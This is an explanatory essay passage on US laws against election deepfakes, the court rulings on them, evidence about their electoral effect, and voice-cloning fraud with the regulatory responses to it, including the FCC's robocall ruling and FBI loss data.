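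The June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) let any registered voter ask a court to stop a deceptive recording, as the 1998 act had done. The final version, from September, gave that right only to the candidate depicted, who needed clear and convincing evidence. It also required "actual malice", the test that public figures must meet in defamation cases, which means knowing that the material was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. It exempted satire and parody. Berman said that the bill would protect voters from being tricked, but it took away a right to sue that they had held for two decades.

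### Cheap fakes and doubtful labels

The Pelosi video can also support the opposite of Berman's conclusion. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, published in September 2019 by the research institute Data & Society, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan placed deepfakes at one end of a range that also includes slowed footage, lookalikes and old clips with false captions. The simpler methods needed little skill and were already doing harm. Paris and Donovan thought the damage depended heavily on who had the power to be believed, so a response aimed only at AI would miss much of the problem.

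AB 730 largely avoids this objection because it covers any intentional manipulation that a reasonable person would believe is authentic, whether or not it was made with AI. The Pelosi video would probably have met that definition, but it would still have been lawful because she was not on a ballot within the next 60 days. The law does not cover genuine footage with a false caption, because the recording is unaltered.

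Danielle Citron doubted that disclaimers would work. In CBS News' *California Lawmaker Proposes Ban On 'Deep Fake' Videos*, she said that people believe video and audio at a visceral level, especially when the content is salacious or fits their views, and that a disclaimer may never reach those who need it. She called disclosure rules a half measure, though the experts in the same report expected an outright ban to face constitutional problems.

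Civil liberties groups, broadcasters and newspaper publishers jointly set out further objections in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Senate Floor Alert AB 730 (Berman)* (2019). They thought labels on some fakes would lead voters to trust whatever had no label. They also argued that federal law kept the bill from applying on social media and to many television advertisements, where voters were most likely to see deepfakes. Finally, they warned that courts would not decide cases before polling day, so a candidate could sue over a genuine recording and use the lawsuit to support the claim that it was fake. Berman had given the liar's dividend as a reason for his bill, but these groups expected the bill to increase it.

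Erwin Chemerinsky supported AB 730, arguing that deepfakes add nothing to public debate and that the bill used the same standard as defamation law, which the Supreme Court had long accepted. In response, the publishers cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), in which a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because Ohio could not guarantee a decision before the election. AB 730 gave cases brought under it priority in court but set no deadline for deciding them. A Senate committee approved the bill by three votes to one, and Newsom signed it on 3 October 2019.

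### What legislators said and what they enacted

Goldberg transcribed 25 committee hearings in ten states, about seven and a half hours of discussion, and compared them with the laws that resulted. The states were California, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin. He sorted the speakers' concerns into three groups: election security, candidates' reputations, and the information voters receive.

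Speakers talked most about voters' need for reliable information. Berman told a Senate committee that "voters have a right to know" when someone has manipulated a recording. Ilana Rubel, a Democratic leader in Idaho, wanted people to be confident that a candidate had really said what they heard. In Michigan, Noah Arbit warned that democracy would end in ruin without some shared reality. Many speakers also said that campaigns have a duty to tell the truth in their advertising.

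Legislators also worried about being deepfaked themselves. Rubel told colleagues that it could happen to anybody on the committee, and she made a deepfake of another legislator but decided not to show it. Goldberg calls this kind of harm "uncontrolled speech", meaning words that seem to come from a person who never said them. A politician can object to it even if the invented words are flattering, so the objection is similar to the consent argument about sexual deepfakes.

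The enacted laws protect candidates much more than they protect voters. Every state that allowed civil lawsuits let candidates sue, and in Washington only candidates can. Utah also lets citizens sue, and Michigan also lets organisations that represent voters sue. Several laws apply only if the maker intended to harm a candidate or the candidate's reputation. None of the ten laws mentions foreign interference, which Berman raised in three nearly identical speeches.

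No speaker used the term "liar's dividend," and only Hughes and Robert Weissman, who spoke for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, alluded to the idea. Hughes said it would become hard to hold people accountable for bad acts because nobody would know whether a video was real. The written analysis of AB 730, which committee members could read, quotes Berman using the term, but none of the members raised the idea aloud.

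Goldberg explains the mismatch as a difference between the risks legislators described and those they wrote into law. Another, simpler explanation is that a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a recognisable injury, and the candidate already qualified as one under defamation law. A voter who has seen a misleading video has usually lost nothing that a court can measure. The changes to AB 730 fit this account, because each one brought the bill closer to defamation law.

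The most useful remedy, an injunction ordering people to stop distributing the fake, can also be hard to get in time. To win one quickly, a candidate must show a strong case at the outset, and many of the laws require proof of what the maker intended. That evidence usually emerges when the two sides exchange documents, and by then the election may be over. Goldberg recommends an easier test for injunctions and letting local officials sue, since a small campaign may not be able to afford a lawyer.

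### Four definitions compared

The same video could be a crime in one state and lawful in the next:

| | Texas (2019) | California, AB 730 (2019) | Minnesota (2023) | Washington (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Deep fake video | Materially deceptive audio or visual media | Deep fake | Synthetic media |
| Media | Video only | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
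| Test | Made with intent to deceive; seems to show a real person doing something that did not happen | A reasonable person would think it authentic and get a fundamentally different impression from the original | So realistic that a reasonable person would believe it; depends on technical means, not on an impersonator | Intentionally manipulated with AI or other digital technology |
| Period | 30 days before an election | 60 days | 90 days, as first enacted | None |
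| Does a label make it lawful? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enforcement | Criminal | Lawsuit by the candidate | Criminal, plus injunctions sought by officials, the candidate or the person depicted | Lawsuit by the candidate |

Texas law uses the popular term "deep fake" but has the narrowest definition. It leaves out audio, so it would not have covered the cloned voice of Joe Biden in the New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024. The definition also depends on the creator's intent, so if someone makes a fake as a joke and a stranger reposts it as real, the video is arguably not a deep fake under Texas law.

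A more recent advertisement is hard to classify under all four laws. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, says that every day of the government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, which printed them, but no footage existed. California's test compares a recording with an unaltered original, and here there was none. Minnesota's test depends on whether the person engaged in the speech shown, and in a sense Schumer did. The four legislatures had been thinking of invented words, but this video could still mislead viewers because Schumer's expression and tone were invented.

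### Copied wording and the model bill

By January 2025, eighteen states had laws on election deepfakes, most of them from 2023 or 2024, according to Larkin (2025) in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*. Seven used the term "synthetic media", six used "materially deceptive media", and only three used "deepfake". In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau cite a Public Citizen count of more than 80 bills since 2019 and report that at least 20 states had laws by mid-2025.

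Some of the wording clearly passed from one state to another. California's AB 730 requires a spoken disclosure that can be "easily heard by the average listener" at the start and end of the recording and at least every two minutes in between. New Hampshire and Delaware adopted the same rule in nearly the same words. Colorado adopted California's requirement that the label be no smaller than the largest other text on the screen. Delaware's definition also includes California's phrase about a "fundamentally different understanding or impression".

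The laws of Washington, Idaho, Delaware, Hawaii and New Hampshire refer to "generative adversarial networks", the technique that Chesney and Citron described in 2018, but none defines the term. By the time these states legislated, most image generators used a different method. The outdated phrase does little harm because the laws also mention other digital technology, but it suggests that drafters were copying one another instead of asking how people now make fakes.

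Public Citizen is one reason the state laws resemble one another. From 2023 it offered legislators a model bill against "deceptive and fraudulent" deepfakes of candidates distributed without a label shortly before an election. New Hampshire's law uses the same phrase, and its drafters may have worked from the model directly or copied another state that had. Weissman's testimony shows that the group also argued its case in person. It asked the Federal Election Commission to act, but in 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology was used. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, describes a campaign with no federal rules on AI and no consensus among the states.

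Larkin describes the New Hampshire robocalls as a catalyst for many states, so the wave of laws had at least two documented causes, an organised campaign and a scandal. But a Georgia bill that would have set a minimum of two years in prison for using AI-generated content to manipulate an election passed the House by a wide margin and then died in the Senate without a vote. To win over senators, one of its sponsors had played them a fabricated recording in which two of the bill's opponents endorsed it.

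### The laws in court

Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. The Supreme Court held in *Alvarez*, the case about military medals, that speech does not lose this protection merely because it is false. Courts do allow penalties for some falsehoods, such as defamation, fraud and perjury, which usually involve a specific injury.

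California enacted two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and covered altered recordings likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or undermine confidence in the result. Any recipient could sue. Satire had to carry a label in type as large as the largest on the screen. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label similar material.

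In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He described it as a parody, but without the kind of label AB 2839 would later require. Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. Kohls sued within minutes of Newsom signing the bill, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Judge John Mendez blocked the law within weeks and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

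The judge issued his final decision in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, on 29 August 2025. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also treated speakers unequally, because it exempted labelled fakes that candidates posted of themselves but gave other people no such exemption.

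Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that AB 2839 failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. He suggested limiting the law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, limiting it to speech that actually causes interference or intimidation, or allowing only candidates who had been harmed to sue. He also relied on evidence that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes and Grok were already working at scale. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez wrote that requiring a label on a parody would "kill the joke".

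The decision creates a problem for legislators' argument that the victims of election deepfakes were voters. AB 2839 reflected that argument by letting any recipient sue, which Mendez considered the most significant way in which the law went beyond defamation and other recognised exceptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, defended the law by comparing it with rules against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. But EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) conceded, in words that Mendez quoted, that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". AB 730's narrower approach might do better in court, but it would leave voters dependent on candidates to sue.

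Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He entered judgment against both laws on the same day (The Washington Times, 2025). Opponents of AB 730 had made the same point about platforms in 2019.

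California appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The plaintiffs replied in March. Two groups that oppose speech restrictions, FIRE and TechFreedom, supported them in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). Kohls's lawyers had listed no decision by August 2026, so AB 2839 was probably not in force for that year's midterm campaign.

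Courts have ruled in different ways elsewhere:

- **Hawaii.** The state's law covered unlabelled fakes from February to the general election in every even-numbered year, and it let organisations representing voters sue. In early 2026 a federal judge struck it down under the First Amendment, in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued California.
- **Minnesota.** The law threatens prison and has no exemption for labelled fakes, yet it has survived so far for procedural reasons. In January 2025 a judge refused to block it, because Kohls's parodies were not realistic enough to fall under it and his fellow plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long to sue. An appeals court agreed later that year. X has sued as well. The state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the case because X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according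 to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.
- **Montana.** In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the ruling as a finding of likely unconstitutionality. Limiting the duty to negative advertisements invites the objection about viewpoint that Mendez had raised.

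In the Minnesota case, the state's expert on misinformation used a chatbot to help draft his statement, which cited studies that did not exist. The judge refused to consider the statement.

Broader laws against election falsehoods also face court challenges. In August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted one conservative group from a separate Minnesota law on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). That law does not single out deepfakes, so rewriting a deepfake statute in neutral terms may not save it.

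None of these decisions settles whether the danger is real. Mendez accepted that it was, and still struck down the law.

### How common the fakes were

Many people expected 2024 to be a test of the threat, because more than 60 countries held national elections. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, looked at 112 national elections held or due since the start of 2023 and found AI-enabled interference in 19 of them. It identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election of July 2024, and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined.

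In December 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an analysis by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of 78 election deepfakes from a worldwide collection kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

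Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using actors, impressionists or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. One video in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired actor. The results support Paris and Donovan's claim that AI was not essential to political deception. The estimate is less convincing as a forecast, because having to find a willing impressionist and pay a few hundred dollars is still an obstacle for someone who wants to make fifty fakes, or one about a school board candidate.

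These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed and miss most of what people send in private messages. They also depend on what qualifies as an incident. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, counted any notable use of AI, including by campaigns. It recorded 215 incidents in 2024 and found AI in use in about four-fifths of the countries with competitive elections. The prediction that fakes of candidates would be everywhere was wrong for 2024, but AI did become ordinary in campaigns, as more modest predictions had said.

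### Whether they changed votes

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is the most often cited case. Two days before the vote, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the clip was fake. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then won by about 23 percent to 18, although exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead.

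The timing matches the warning exactly, but it does not show that the clip decided the result. In 2024 Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik pointed out in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that Slovakia already had low trust in institutions, an active pro-Russian media scene and politicians who spread false claims themselves. An exit poll can also be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as supporters of one party declining to answer. Measuring the clip's effect would require a group of similar voters who had not heard it, and nobody has found one.

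The Slovak case is also evidence against a common remedy, the pre-election silence period. The clip appeared during the 48 hours before the vote, when the law restricted campaigning and election coverage. The rule was meant to protect voters from last-minute influence, but it made it harder for Šimečka and the press to answer the clip.

Ireland had a similar case with the opposite result. Days before the presidential election of October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. The video was convincing and could have kept her supporters at home. She condemned it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63 percent of the vote. Her lead was so large that the video could have cost her some votes without anyone noticing, so the case shows only that a late fake does not always decide an election.

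The Turing Institute's researchers found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result of the 2024 American presidential election, though they added that the data were too poor to rule it out. Other research gives reason to expect small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as door-knocking and leaflets, in American general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on vote choice was zero. Most voters in such elections are already loyal to a party, and a fake scandal would have to overcome that loyalty just as a real one would.

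This reasoning is weakest for primaries and local elections, where voters know little about the candidates and have no party label to guide them. Goldberg points out that these races often have no local newspaper to expose a fake and no candidates with the money to sue. Researchers are also least likely to study these elections, so the absence of evidence there means little. A fake that tells people not to vote or gives them the wrong date may also work differently from one that attacks a candidate, because it does not have to change anyone's opinion.

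### Fakes that nobody has to believe

Campaigns themselves frequently use deepfakes, often with little attempt to deceive. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed genuine photographs with apparently AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser during the pandemic. The radio host Mark Kaye posted a fake picture of Trump with a group of smiling Black women and told the BBC that he was a "storyteller", not a photojournalist. In 2024 AI Forensics found that French far-right parties were using unlabelled AI-generated images of migrants in their campaigns.

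The laws fit these cases badly, although the Fauci pictures resemble what legislators had in mind. Kaye's picture flatters the candidate, so AB 2839 would not have covered it, and invented migrants are not candidates. Yet pictures like these may influence how people see a party or a group even if no one believes the events shown took place. In the experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, a video affected people's judgment of someone even when they believed the warning that it was fake. If the same holds for political images, a label would correct a factual belief but leave much of the impression intact. Cartoonists have produced such impressions for centuries, and American courts strongly protect their work.

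By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using the technique openly. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking a Senate seat in Georgia, released a video in which a fabricated Jon Ossoff, the Democratic incumbent, says he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Georgia's bill had died the year before. The Schumer advertisement carried a small AI label, but critics objected that many viewers would miss it. Studies of the midterms will take time, but these examples already differ from the original warning, which was that an anonymous forger would release a secret recording on the last weekend before the vote. The makers were known, the videos appeared about a year before the vote, and their targets had ample time to respond.

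The laws have seldom been used against deepfakes or voice clones. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under them during the 2024 elections and called them largely symbolic. New Hampshire used older laws to charge the man behind the robocalls there. Supporters can reply that the laws deter campaigns, which have lawyers and must protect their reputations, and that successful deterrence would produce no court cases. Comparing campaigns in states with and without such laws would be a fair test of that claim.

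## Cloned voices as a means of fraud

A thief with a cloned voice has to fool only one person for a few minutes, while someone using a fake of a candidate to change an election has to persuade many voters. Since 2019, journalists, security companies and regulators have warned that criminals can copy anyone's voice from seconds of audio and use it to rob relatives and employers. Almost nobody defends the thieves, so these warnings have caused little argument about free speech. The main disagreement is over the remedy. Some lawmakers want rules on cloning itself, while others think telephone companies and banks are better placed to stop the theft.

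### How a few seconds of audio can be enough

Earlier speech software needed hours of recordings of the person it imitated. Developers now train a model in advance on speech from thousands of people, so it learns how voices differ. The user adds a short sample of one person's voice, and the software works out a numerical description of that person's pitch, tone and accent. It can then read out any typed text in a similar voice. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system trained on about 60,000 hours of speech that could imitate a new speaker from three seconds of audio. Another technique, voice conversion, changes a caller's voice during the call, so the caller can answer questions in another voice.

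Three seconds of audio contain little about how a girl sounds when she is terrified or what she calls her mother. A scammer can hide these gaps by having the cloned voice cry and speak only briefly before an accomplice takes over the call.

The "three seconds" figure reached the public mainly through McAfee, which sells security software. In May 2023 it announced that three seconds of audio could produce an 85 percent voice match. Its researchers had tried more than a dozen cloning tools and scored the results themselves, so the 85 percent is not the share of listeners a clone would fool.

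The claim that one in four people have encountered a voice-clone scam comes from the same announcement. McAfee commissioned an online survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries. Ten percent said a scammer had targeted them with a cloned voice, and another 15 percent said it had happened to someone they knew. One victim may have many acquaintances, so the combined 25 percent isn't an estimate of how many people scammers have targeted. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was a clone.

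### The best-known cases

The Wall Street Journal reported the first famous case in August 2019. The head of a British energy company had taken a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He said he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The caller rang again to say the parent company had repaid the money, and a third time to ask for more, but by then the victim was suspicious.

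The account came from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the company. The insurer's fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed the thieves had used commercial software, and he had tested one such product on his own voice. But nobody published a recording of the call, and investigators identified no suspects. A skilled mimic could have produced the same evidence, and holding a live conversation in a cloned voice was difficult in 2019.

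Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a call she had received that January. She heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man demanded a ransom of $1 million, which he later reduced to $50,000. Her daughter was safe on a ski trip, and DeStefano paid nothing. By her account, an emergency operator suggested that AI was involved.

DeStefano was certain that she had heard her daughter, and the caller may well have used a voice clone, but her certainty doesn't prove it. The FBI had known about "virtual kidnapping" calls for about two decades before her case. In the older version, an accomplice screams for help and a frightened parent supplies the child's name, so the call would have been terrifying even without a clone.

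The case with the best evidence involved a video meeting rather than a telephone call. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. He suspected a scam, but changed his mind after a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million). Hong Kong police said that everyone else in the meeting was fake and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim. The case shows that fake colleagues can overcome a sensible person's doubts, but it only weakly supports the claim about three seconds of audio, because senior executives leave hours of recordings online.

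### The New Hampshire robocalls

The case with the greatest effect on law involved no theft. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the voice used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to "save" their vote for the general election in November. Prosecutors alleged that the call implied that they could not vote in both elections. The caller ID showed a number linked to a prominent New Hampshire Democrat.

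Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. He had done some work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but said he had acted alone. Kramer later said he had wanted to warn people about AI. According to Fortune (2024), he also told reporters that the call had not suppressed turnout, because Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden could have won easily even if some of his supporters had stayed at home, though nobody has shown how many did.

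On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, published a ruling on cloned voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act generally forbids calls to homes and mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called, but Congress had not defined "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words. Callers who use one therefore need consent and must identify themselves at the start of the message.

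The FCC's reasoning predated the New Hampshire robocalls. When the commission opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023, it said that the 1991 law appeared to cover voice cloning. On 16 January 2024, five days before the robocalls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this, and no one who commented on the inquiry opposed the conclusion. The robocalls probably made the ruling more urgent and certainly made it better known.

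The focus on fraud also influenced the ruling, partly through press coverage. The commissioners wrote that a clone could convince someone that a relative needed help, and cited newspaper and television reports of such calls. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks said that real examples were "no longer theoretical" and described parents who had heard their child's voice claiming to have been kidnapped. He cited a CNN story about DeStefano, treating her suspicion as an established example, although the headline said only that she "believes" scammers cloned her daughter's voice.

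In a press release headed "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", the FCC (2024) promised state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams. Lawyers writing for JD Supra noted that the ruling still allows companies to use AI voices in calls to people who have consented. The law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024) described the decision as confirming existing law. That confirmation was still useful because it removed an argument that telemarketers might have made in court. Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, and the FCC can impose fines.

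The FCC's main reason for calling cloned voices artificial is harder to apply when a criminal speaks into voice-conversion software during a live call, because a person is speaking the words. Courts may also disagree with the FCC, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges hearing lawsuits under the 1991 Act do not have to accept the commission's interpretation. But one federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound that AI produces, which suggests that judges may reach the same result as the FCC.

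### What happened to Kramer

Prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, punishable by three and a half to seven years in prison, and with impersonating a candidate, punishable by up to a year in jail. In June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted him of all charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers made two arguments that did not depend on the voice being cloned. They said the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary.

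The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, under a 2010 law unrelated to AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million after vouching for the false number. In 2023 the commission had fined two men $5,134,000 under the 1991 Act for robocalls that discouraged voting in 2020. Their recorded message did not use AI to imitate anyone. The similar penalties suggest that regulators already had most of the powers they needed.

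The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting group, and three voters also sued Kramer and three companies. The plaintiffs relied on the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone law and two New Hampshire election laws, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). In the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs’ Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024), the plaintiffs disputed Lingo's argument that its deal with the FCC made a court order less necessary. All three companies eventually settled, and two of them acknowledged that the call could have intimidated voters, according to the League of Women Voters.

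Kramer never appeared in the civil case. On 21 November 2025 a judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, ordered him to pay the voters $22,500 and permanently barred him from similar conduct. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay that sum or the FCC's fine and called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. Because he did not contest the claims, the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule on cloned voices after hearing both sides.

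Goldberg argues that older election laws are inadequate for deepfakes because legislators wrote them to protect people's ability to vote, whereas a misleading advertisement threatens something different. Unusually, the Biden call was meant to keep people from voting, so the older laws should have suited it well. The jury's verdict therefore strengthens the case for clearer laws, but a rule on AI would not have corrected the defects that the defence exploited, which were in the definitions of an election and a candidate.

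### The impersonation rule and new state crimes

The federal wire fraud statute, which predates voice cloning, also covers thefts that use cloned voices. It prohibits schemes to obtain money by lying over a telephone or the internet, with or without AI, and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases.

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, made a rule against impersonating governments and businesses that took effect in April 2024. It forbids posing as a tax office or a bank, for example, and lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. The FTC began work on the rule in 2021 because the Supreme Court had taken away its usual means of recovering money for victims, not because of voice cloning.

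The rule does not cover someone who poses as a grandson. When the FTC announced it in February 2024, the agency proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and cited AI as a reason. The agency also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, people will use for illegal impersonation. Doing so would treat voice-cloning companies somewhat as the EU now treats makers of nudifying apps.

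Several states have passed criminal laws that specifically cover fabricated media. In 2025 New Jersey made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to produce or share deceptive audio or video for use in certain other crimes. Pennsylvania's "digital forgery" law of the same year treats a fake as a more serious offence if it is part of a scheme to defraud. Texas made financial exploitation with artificially generated media an offence and let victims sue. These laws give state prosecutors another charge and may lengthen sentences, but taking money by deception was already a crime in all three states. As with older laws, the police first have to find the caller, who may be abroad.

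### What the loss figures separate

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online fraud. In its report on 2025, published in April 2026, it separated out complaints involving AI for the first time. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to the trade website PPC Land:

| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|
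| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble | Just over $5 million | Not given |

AI appears in about 4 percent of the losses reported to the FBI. Most of that money is lost to investment fraud, which may involve chatbots, fake celebrity videos or invented profiles as well as cloned voices. Calls from a supposed grandchild, which helped make voice cloning famous, account for less than 1 percent of AI-related losses. In business email fraud, criminals sometimes follow a message with a call in an executive's cloned voice, but the FBI's figure doesn't separate these cases from those in which a chatbot wrote the message.

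The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the person complaining mentions AI. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, calls the total a minimum in *FBI* (2026), because many victims never realise that a voice or face was fake. That is probably right for investment fraud. Distress scams can also be wrongly labelled as AI-related, since a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call from a human impersonator. The FBI did not track AI in 2024, so its figures cannot show whether AI-related losses are growing.

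The FTC's impersonation figures do not separate out scams that use AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). But reported losses to all fraud rose by nearly 430 percent over the same period, to $15.9 billion, according to the agency's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026). Impostors' share of the losses therefore shrank as voice cloning became easy. That is not what we would expect from a wave of cloned relatives and bosses, though clones could still play a large role because investment scammers may also use them. Among people who reported how they were contacted, text messages were the most common method, and the largest losses began on social media.

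The two agencies' totals cannot be added together, because the FBI passes its complaints to the FTC's database. Both totals also miss most victims. Allowing for this, the FTC estimates that fraud of every kind may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Full figures for 2026 are not yet available, and *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026), published on 1 December, still used the FBI's count for 2025.

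### How well people hear the difference

A cloned voice can deceive someone by sounding human or by sounding like a particular person, and most experiments have tested the first. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who recognised the synthetic clips 73 percent of the time. The researchers made those clips with software that was already outdated.

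In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested whether voice clones from the company ElevenLabs sounded like the people they copied and whether listeners could recognize them as AI. Listeners judged that a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified clones as AI about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. This is good evidence that cloned voices can pass for their owners, at least among strangers.

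For *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), Erscoi and Kinnunen asked 47 American listeners in December 2025 to mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Five clips were real, five were fully synthetic and ten were real recordings with synthetic passages spliced in. The researchers divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and checked which ones the listeners had marked.

Listeners marked only 8.3 percent of the windows in fully synthetic clips. This figure can understate how often they noticed a fake, because someone who marked one odd word in a wholly synthetic clip had noticed a problem but still scored badly. When the researchers pooled everyone's marks, the group classed all five of these clips as partly synthetic and classed four of the five real clips correctly. Listeners tended to be overconfident, and a label stating that a clip came from a verified source had no reliable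 effect on their accuracy.

A telephone scam differs from these tests in ways that could make a fake voice harder or easier to detect. The participants expected fakes and could listen carefully, and in the third study they could replay each clip as often as they liked. A parent hears a crying child once, without warning, over a telephone line. But the parent knows the child's real voice, and none of these studies tested people on their own relatives.

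### Safeguards at the telephone company and the bank

There is no good evidence that any rule aimed at AI has reduced losses. The FBI has only one year of data on AI-related fraud, and the state crimes are too new to assess. The FTC's impersonation rule offers a partial test, although it covers every method of impersonation. Reported losses to people posing as government officials rose from $866 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). That increase was about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent for fraud as a whole. The rule may have slowed the growth, but criminals could equally have moved into investment fraud.

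Critics of AI-specific rules argue that a scam has to pass through a telephone network and a payment system whatever voice the criminal uses. Regulators may be unable to reach the caller, but the carrier and the bank have offices and licences. The FTC told Congress in March that it prioritizes action against American companies that help foreign scammers. It has sent more than 30 warnings to internet telephone companies that let illegal calls into the country. In 2025 it reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor that had collected money for alleged tech-support scammers.

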